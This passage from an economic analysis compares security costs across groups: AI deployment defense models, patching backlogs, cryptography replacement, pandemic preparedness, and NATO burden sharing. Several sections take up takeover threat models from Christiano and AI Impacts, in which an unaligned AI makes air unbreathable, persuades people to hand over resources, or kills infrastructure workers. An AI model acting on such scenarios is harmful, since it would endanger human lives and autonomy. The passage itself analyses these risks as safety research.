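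More capable AI is also worth more. In the next table, λ is 2, and a units of AI produce (c + 3)a − a²/2 before security costs. The 3 represents gains from good organization, and the last term is the rising cost of fitting more AI into the firm.

| Capability (c) | Defense per unit of AI | Amount of AI deployed | Defense spending as a share of what the AI produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0% |
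| 2 | 1 | 2 | 25% |
| 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 32% |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 33% |
| 50 | 9 | 34 | 25% |
| 200 | 19 | 164 | 16% |

As capability rises from 0.5 to 2, the firm deploys less AI because the cost of security rises faster than the benefits. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. At higher capability, the benefits grow faster. Under these assumptions, defense per unit of AI keeps rising as AI improves, but its share of what the AI produces peaks at about a third and then declines.

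The firm can shorten that stage by limiting what each AI system may see and do. At a capability of 4.5, cutting λ from 2 to 0.5 lowers defense per unit of AI from 2 to 0.5 and raises deployment from 2.5 to 5.5. Many organizations could do this. Choi cites a 2026 survey in which 74% of organizations gave their AI agents more privileges than necessary.

Choi's model does not include attackers who improve over time. If AI makes them k times as effective, the same steps give

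d/a = √(kλc) − k.

Defense spending can stay the same while the danger grows. With λc at 9, a fourfold improvement in attack leaves defense spending at 2 units per unit of AI but doubles the chance of a breach from one third to two thirds. At a ninefold improvement, the firm stops defending its AI.

### When to deter, repair or accept losses

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, let the attacker respond to the defender's choices. In a Stackelberg model, one side moves first and the other sees the move before acting. Here the defender first decides how fast it will discover flaws and how fast it will repair a break-in. The attacker then decides how hard to search for a way in. It gives up if

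discovery rate × repair rate ≥ T,

where T is the value of access per unit of time, multiplied by the attacker's search productivity and divided by the cost of its effort. Fast repair helps to deter attacks because a break-in that lasts an hour is worth less than one that lasts a month. If the product of the two rates is below T, the attacker breaks in with probability

1 − √(discovery rate × repair rate / T).

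With both rates at 1 and T at 4, that is 50%.

One unit of discovery costs p and one unit of repair costs q. If the defender has to increase both rates to deter the attacker, the lowest combined cost is 2√(pqT). Making the attacker's search four times as productive multiplies T by four. The table shows how the cost then depends on what AI does for the defender.

| Case | p | q | T | Cost of deterrence |
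|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| AI helps only the attacker | 1 | 1 | 16 | 8 |
| AI also makes discovery four times cheaper | 0.25 | 1 | 16 | 4 |
| AI makes both discovery and repair four times cheaper | 0.25 | 0.25 | 16 | 2 |

If AI improves discovery and repair as much as attack, deterrence gets cheaper. If it improves only discovery, the cost stays the same. A defender that cannot use AI pays twice as much.

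That defender may decide that deterrence is no longer worth the price. Suppose the discovery and repair rates both start at 1 and a break-in costs the defender 10 per unit of time. Before AI, deterring the attacker is the cheapest choice. If AI then helps only the attacker, the defender does better to leave discovery at 1, raise the repair rate to about 2.8 and accept a 58% chance of a break-in. The defender buys neither extra discovery nor extra repair if both cost more than the losses they would prevent.

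Majumdar and Chavan also ask whether testing and repair can ever be finished, and for a fixed system they can. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, each round of testing has at least a 10% chance of finding any flaw that remains, and every repair works and lasts. After 116 rounds, there is at least a 99% chance that no flaws are left. Starting with 10,000 flaws adds only 23 rounds.

Defenders can stop every attack much sooner if each repair stops a whole family of attacks. If each test tries one of 1,000 possible attacks at random and each repair stops only that attack, stopping all of them takes about 7,500 tests on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair stops an entire family, it takes about 29 tests. This supports efforts to eliminate whole classes of bugs instead of fixing bugs one by one.

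A system that keeps adding features may never be free of flaws, even if testers eventually find each one. If every round adds 50 flaws and testers fix a tenth of those that remain, the backlog settles at about 500. Repairs are then a permanent expense, which depends on how many flaws new code adds. Majumdar and Chavan did not fit their numbers to real attacks. They also stress that real repairs can fail and that later updates can undo them.

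### Organizations that fall behind

A software fix does not protect an organization that fails to install it. Murphy and Stone describe "trailing-edge organizations" that rely on old software, employ few security staff and install updates slowly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

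Such neglect could be rational while skilled attackers were scarce. If breaking into a small firm takes $10,000 of expert labor and brings in $2,000, nobody will bother. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the firm becomes a profitable target even though nothing about it has changed. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attacks cheaper, let people without technical training carry them out, and make attackers harder to trace.

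Attackers can use a published security patch to find weaknesses in unpatched machines, and AI also gives organizations less time to install the patch. One of the two authors used Claude Sonnet 3.5, an AI model available at the time, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, using their public descriptions and the programs' revision histories.

The 2017 WannaCry attack shows how much damage can result from delay in installing security fixes. The program, which locked people's files and demanded a ransom, began to spread two months after Microsoft had released a fix. It caused more than $4 billion in losses but earned its makers only about $250,000. Nearly all the damage was therefore destruction, which reduces the victims' share of resources but gives the attackers little.

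The other attack hit the American credit agency Equifax, which installed an urgent security patch within days but missed one old application. Intruders got in through that application two months later, went unnoticed for 76 days, and stole the records of about 148 million people. An internal audit had found problems with the company's update process years earlier.

AI that keeps track of a company's software could have found the forgotten application. But Murphy and Stone point out that each company would have to fit such a tool to its own systems, which can take months or years. If many companies started only after a wave of attacks, they would also compete for the same few security experts. Large software suppliers can spare their customers some of this work by installing fixes for them. Still, many trailing-edge organizations are likely to face better attackers well before they have better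 defenses, even if AI eventually makes defense cheaper for everyone.

### What happened in 2026

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than double the figure for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year.

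More recorded flaws do not necessarily mean less safety, because a flaw that AI finds in old code was already there, and finding it gives the defender a chance to fix it. VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. But since the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has doubled too, from under 700 to about 1,400, which means more work for organizations that were already slow to install fixes.

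Repair of software flaws has not kept up with discovery. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of a public ledger in which the AI company Anthropic lists flaws found by its AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed.

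As late as 2025, Murphy and Stone wrote that producing repairs was not holding security back. Google's security researchers said that 96.9% of the flaws they reported to suppliers were fixed before the deadline for making them public. That figure is not directly comparable with the ledger's, since recent reports have had less time to lead to repairs and many free programs depend on a few volunteers. But the ledger suggests that AI has so far made finding flaws much cheaper than fixing them. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, that leaves the cost of deterrence about the same.

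Security spending is small compared with the economy. Murphy and Stone cite a projection by the research firm Gartner of $213 billion for 2025. That was about 4% of the world's spending on information technology, which Gartner put at roughly $5.4 trillion, and 0.18% of world output. Military spending was about 14 times as high. If AI doubled a group's security spending to 0.37% of output and a rival spent nothing, the group's size relative to its rival would halve in about 3,800 years at a 5% return, or 630 years at 30%. These figures leave out much of the cost of in-house staff and all losses from attacks, so the full cost of insecurity is higher.

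The 2026 data show a large transition cost, because defenders are working through decades of accumulated flaws. For any one program, that work can end. The data do not yet show a permanently higher burden. Evidence of one would be new software producing flaws as fast as AI finds them, or spending staying high after the backlog shrinks. AI-written code could raise or lower the burden, because it may contain fewer flaws per line but there is much more of it. The spending projection predates the surge, so it cannot settle the question.

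### Replacing weakened cryptography

Some repairs require nearly everyone to change at once. On December 5, 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

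Users of those algorithms will have to replace them even if nobody ever attacks them. An organization has to find every program and device that uses the old algorithms, update or replace each one, and check that it can still communicate with the others. The White House's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) estimated that moving US civilian agencies to standards designed to resist quantum computers would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. That is roughly 0.002% of US output a year, but the estimate covers only part of the government and none of the private sector.

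The new weaknesses do not affect those newer standards, so they mostly bring forward a switch that was already due. Anthropic and OpenAI both moved up their own switches to the first half of 2027. Hurrying could raise the cost, because organizations may have to replace equipment before it wears out and compete for the same specialists. Switching cannot protect messages that someone has already copied and stored to decrypt later.

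A one-time cost has a much smaller effect on a group's resources than a yearly one. Suppose switching algorithms costs a group 1% of one year's output, and all of it comes out of investment at a 5% return. The group ends up 0.05% smaller, and the gap does not grow. Paying 1% of output every year would leave it 4.9% smaller after a century and 14% smaller after three centuries. Rivals that use the same algorithms also have to switch, so even a large cost may not change their shares much. The main exception would be a group that found a weakness in the algorithms first and kept it secret, since it could protect its own messages while reading everyone else's.

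The new standards may not last either. If each replacement costs 1% of a year's output, replacing them every ten years would cost an average of 0.1% of output a year, and replacing them every two years would cost 0.5%. If AI keeps finding weaknesses that quickly, the transition costs will in effect become permanent.

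## Which groups must pay more for the same safety

Replacing weakened cryptography costs rivals about the same if they all use the same algorithms. Other kinds of protection cost much more for groups with more weak points, less money or a more dangerous location. These differences affect resource shares more than the overall price of defense does, because the share formula depends only on the gap between the groups' burdens.

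### Bodies that need air and food

Christiano lists "human fragility" among the ways his strategy-stealing assumption could fail. People need breathable air and food, which an AI may not need.

Suppose an AI made the atmosphere unbreathable. People would need sealed buildings with their own air supply, and most would probably die before anyone could build enough of them.

If shelter cost $10,000 per person per year, protecting 8 billion people would cost $80 trillion, or about 70% of current world output. If the economy grew tenfold and the population did not, the same protection would take only 7% of output. In Christiano's 99-to-1 world, a fixed cost of this size would eventually lower the human share from 99% to about 97%, provided that humans reinvested everything else. That assumption is generous, because they would also need to buy food. If the cost instead stayed at 70% of output as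 the economy grew, an AI with no such expense would catch up with humans after about 130 years at a 5% return, or 22 years at 30%.

Humans also need to survive because they have not yet decided what they want from the future. Sheltering a few thousand people would take few resources and preserve humanity's ability to decide, but it would not adequately defend everyone else.

### Minds that need company

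Christiano applies the same idea to the mind and calls it "persuasion as fragility". People learn, trade and make plans by talking to each other. A sufficiently persuasive AI could use that contact to change what they want, so staying safe might mean restricting what they read and whom they talk to. If isolation lowered a group's return by a twentieth, the group would shrink to half its size relative to an unaffected rival in about 280 years at a 5% return, or 46 years at 30%.

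Staying in contact could be worse. In his exchange with Wei Dai, Christiano was particularly concerned that people would give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. If the humans in the 99-to-1 world gave away 1% of their resources this way, the AI's holdings would nearly double. Spending the same amount on protection would lower the human share by only 0.01 percentage points.

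AI systems can be manipulated too, for example when a hacker takes control of the AI that handles a firm's payments. The case that humans would pay more than AI systems for protection is therefore weaker for minds than for bodies.

### What machines depend on

Christiano counters that machines' reliance on complex infrastructure is also a liability. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed the people who run power grids and make computer chips would destroy the system that keeps it running. It might learn to do their work itself, but it could not be confident of success without testing the whole supply chain. Robots with hands as capable as human ones would reduce the risk, but the AI would still need the skills, since most people have such hands but cannot make a chip.

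An AI that depends on human workers has to keep them alive, so it shares their need for air and food. The burden gap appears only once machines can maintain and replace themselves. Trammell and Patel also expect very high returns under full automation, so the gap would appear just when gaps start to compound fastest.

The counterpoint is weaker if humans rely on AI of their own. They then have to protect power plants and chip factories as well as their bodies, while the rival AI has to protect only its machines. Dependence on infrastructure would give humans an advantage only if they could go without it longer than the AI could.

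### The price of protection from disease

Disease is the best-documented threat that can harm people but not machines. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that an adequate worldwide system for preventing and responding to pandemics, including disease surveillance and laboratories, would cost $31.1 billion a year. A 2021 White House plan called for $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, with $24.2 billion for vaccines and much of the rest for treatments, tests, early warning and protective equipment. In 2022 the administration asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years.

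These plans do not include the full cost of cleaner indoor air. Lidia Morawska and colleagues wrote in *Science* in 2021 that the necessary ventilation would probably add less than 1% to the construction cost of a typical building. One percent of US construction spending is about $21 billion a year, excluding older buildings and the energy to run the equipment.

The International Monetary Fund estimated in early 2022 that COVID-19 would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024.

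| Expense or loss | Share of output |
|---|---|
| Worldwide preparedness, 2022 estimate | 0.03% of world output a year |
| White House plan, 2021 | 0.03% to 0.04% of US output a year |
| White House budget request, 2022 | 0.07% of US output a year |
| Cleaner air in new US buildings | At most 0.07% of US output a year |
| Output lost to COVID-19 through 2024 | 16% of one year's world output |

The worldwide system would pay for itself if it prevented one loss as large as COVID-19's every 440 years, even without counting the lives saved. The burden would be tiny even if humans paid 0.03% of output every year and an AI paid nothing. Humans' resources relative to the AI's would take about 46,000 years to halve at a 5% return, or 7,700 years at 30%.

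These estimates rest mainly on natural outbreaks. An enemy that designed diseases to defeat existing defenses could make protection much more expensive. As a rough guide to a severe case, world output in 2020 was about 6% lower than the IMF had forecast before the pandemic. If only humans bore a permanent 6% burden, their resources would halve relative to an AI's in about 230 years at a 5% return, or 39 years at 30%.

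Protection from disease also costs poor countries a larger share of their output. A program that costs $10 per person takes 1% of output in a country that produces $1,000 per person and about 0.01% in one that produces $80,000. In 2021 an expert panel set up by the G20, a group of large economies, thought low- and middle-income countries would need to raise public spending on health by about 1% of output. Much of that money would improve ordinary health care too, so only part of it counts as a security burden.

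### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

The protection people need depends partly on how many others could deliberately cause an outbreak. AI might increase that number by teaching laboratory skills to people without training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that represented steps in making a virus. All could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters turned off.

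Only four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without it, too few for the difference to be significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further before failing. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI typically increased success 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

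A 1.4-fold increase would lower the cost of each success by about 30%, and a 2.62-fold increase would lower it by about 60%. Both increases are smaller than the fourfold improvement in attack used earlier to illustrate computer security. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because the participants were novices, some hardly used the AI, and models have improved since.

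Developers' later assessments are less reassuring. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold, for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for help with new kinds. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. These assessments measure what models can do, not how much more societies would have to spend on protection.

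### Why the largest ally pays more

An army that deters a common enemy protects every ally, including those that did not help pay for it. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) showed in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that when each ally decides for itself how much to spend, the larger ones tend to pay more than their share.

Their example has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose they produce 200 and 100 units a year, and each would spend 5% of its output on defense if it were alone. Big Atlantis would buy 10 units and Little Atlantis 5. If they form an alliance without changing their spending, each has 15 units of defense. That is more than either thinks worth paying for, so both cut back. Big Atlantis still wants a total of 10 units, which is twice what Little Atlantis would have bought alone. In the simplest version of the model, Little Atlantis therefore buys nothing and Big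 Atlantis buys all 10 units.

| | Big Atlantis's burden | Little Atlantis's burden | Combined spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 5% | 5% | 15 units |
| Allied | 5% | 0% | 10 units |

The alliance lowers the combined burden from 5% to 3.3%, so the two countries together gain share relative to an outsider that still spends 5%. But their own burdens now differ by five percentage points. At a 5% return, Big Atlantis would go from twice the size of Little Atlantis to about 1.6 times its size after a century. In a more realistic version, Little Atlantis may still contribute, because free protection leaves it with more money for everything, including defense. Its burden would still be lighter than its ally's.

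The allies also end up with too little defense. At 10 units, Big Atlantis values an extra unit at what it costs, and Little Atlantis values it at perhaps half as much. Together they value it at more than its cost, but neither has a reason to buy it alone. Olson and Zeckhauser show that the allies could fix this by splitting the cost of each extra unit in proportion to how much each values it, which would also remove the larger ally's tendency to overpay.

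The tendency can disappear in a major war. A country in great danger may use help from allies to become safer instead of cutting its own budget. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American mobilization added more and more to Allied strength.

Countries also spend more when their armies serve purposes that their allies do not share. Olson and Zeckhauser mention Portugal, which was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and point out that allies may arm because they distrust each other. An alliance whose members quarrel can therefore have larger forces than a harmonious one, though it will probably coordinate them less well.

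Critics summarized by E-IR, an international relations website, object that large allies are not simply being exploited, because their defense spending can also increase their influence over other allies, support their own arms industries, and pay for forces they can use for national purposes. These benefits may return some of the resources that a leading power spends on its allies' safety.

### Who pays in NATO

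Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory on 1964 data from 14 members of NATO. The United States, the largest economy, spent 9.0% of its output on defense, and Luxembourg, the smallest, spent 1.7%. Members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of output on defense, with a statistically significant rank correlation of 0.49. Portugal was an exception, with the second-smallest economy but the second-largest share.

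The pattern did not last. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, found almost no evidence that rich allies carried the burden of poor ones between 1999 and 2009, but they found some for 2010. Zoroğlu (2025), in *Three Essays on Institutional Design and the Provision of Public Goods*, found that European members' burdens between 1993 and 2022 matched their likely benefits from the alliance more closely when the measure of benefits included each country's distance from Russia as well as its output and population.

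Nearness to Russia is even easier to see in the latest figures. The next table uses NATO estimates for 2026 reported in ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), from an Estonian think tank. The US figure is from Jassem (2026), in *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence?*

| Member | Defense spending as a share of output |
|---|---|
| Lithuania | 5.33% |
| Estonia | 5.11% |
| Latvia | 4.92% |
| Poland | 4.68% |
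| Greece | 3.65% |
| United States | About 3.2% |
| All members except the United States | 2.53% |
| Slovenia | 1.61% |

The four countries with the heaviest burdens all border Russia, and three of them have very small economies. Olson and Zeckhauser expected that a country on an enemy's border might value defense more and pay more for it. Greece's place in the table fits their point about distrust between allies, because it has a long-standing rivalry with Türkiye, another NATO member. In 2026, location explains the heaviest burdens much better than size does.

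The United States still pays somewhat more than its share. Airforce Technology (2026) reports that the country had 52% of the allies' combined output in 2025 and 60% of their defense spending. But the gap has narrowed since 2014. Jassem puts the US burden that year at 3.71%, and NATO puts that of the European members and Canada together at 1.4%. At a 5% return, that gap of 2.3 percentage points would have halved America's size relative to its allies in about 600 years if it had lasted, while the present gap of about 0.7 points would take more than 2,000 years. The larger gap between Lithuania and Slovenia would take about 370 years.

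NATO members already share some expenses by formula, but these are small. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) puts the alliance's common funds at about $5.2 billion in 2025, roughly 0.4% of what its members spent on defense. The United States pays only 14.9% of these funds, although it produces about half of the members' combined output.

### The 5% commitment

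At a summit in 2025, NATO's members set a target of spending 5% of output on defense and related needs by 2035, and Spain obtained an exemption. At least 3.5% must go to core defense, and up to 1.5% can go to related needs, such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks or preparing civilians for emergencies. If every member except Spain met the target exactly, burdens within the alliance would be almost equal, and the remaining gaps would be with Spain and with countries outside NATO.

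In its *Defence Investment Update* (2026), NATO expects five members to meet the 3.5% target this year and 17 to meet the 1.5% target. The 1.5% target may be easier partly because governments have more freedom in what they count. According to *Bang for the Buck?* (2026) from ISDP, a Swedish research institute, the 1.5% category has no agreed accounting definition, so part of the combined 5% total is unmeasured.

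Core spending is also hard to compare. NATO's definition includes military pensions but excludes civil defense. The United States funds some military costs, such as veterans' benefits, outside its main defense budget, while European countries fund some of theirs through public health care and pension systems. ISDP thinks NATO's rules correct part of this difference. National figures can also differ from NATO's, as when Estonia's prime minister put the country's core spending at 5.4% of output and NATO estimated 5.11%.

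Even official figures for a past year can change. CSIS reported that all 31 members with armed forces had reached 2% in 2025. ICDS, using revised figures based on actual spending, found that Czechia, Slovenia and Albania had not. Errors of a few tenths of a percentage point hardly affect the gap between Lithuania and Slovenia but matter for the much smaller gap between the United States and its allies.

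Dollar totals can also be misleading, because soldiers and equipment cost less in some countries. *Allies surpassed the US in military budget purchasing power last year* (Höller, 2026) reports an analysis by *The Economist* that adjusts for these price differences. After the adjustment, America's treaty allies in Europe, Canada and Asia together spent 111% as much as the United States in 2025, although their unadjusted total was about $200 billion lower. So a country with low wages can buy more protection with the same share of its output.

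### Sources of a burden gap

The table combines these differences with those from computer security and the models of arming. The best-documented gaps are between human groups. The gap between humans and self-sufficient machines could be the largest, but it has no historical precedent.

| Source of the gap | Whom it disfavors | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Need for air, food and protection from disease | Humans facing an AI that can maintain itself | The vulnerability is certain, but the cost of protection against such an AI is unknown |
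| Openness to persuasion | Humans, if AI persuades them more easily than they can manipulate it | Mostly argument, with no estimate of the cost |
| Dependence on power grids and chip factories | AI, and humans who rely on AI | Strong today, but automation could change it |
| Health protection priced per person | Poor countries | Official cost estimates, which overlap with ordinary health care |
| Few security staff and old software | Poorly resourced organizations | Good evidence of weakness, but little on the size of the gap |
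| A border with a hostile country | Front-line states | Strong, from NATO budgets and Ukraine |
| A larger opponent | Smaller countries | Moderate, from long-run data and present rivals |
| Shared safety in an alliance | The largest member | Strong theory and 1964 data, but mixed evidence since |
| A rival that has no fear of attack | Groups known to be peaceful | Mainly models |
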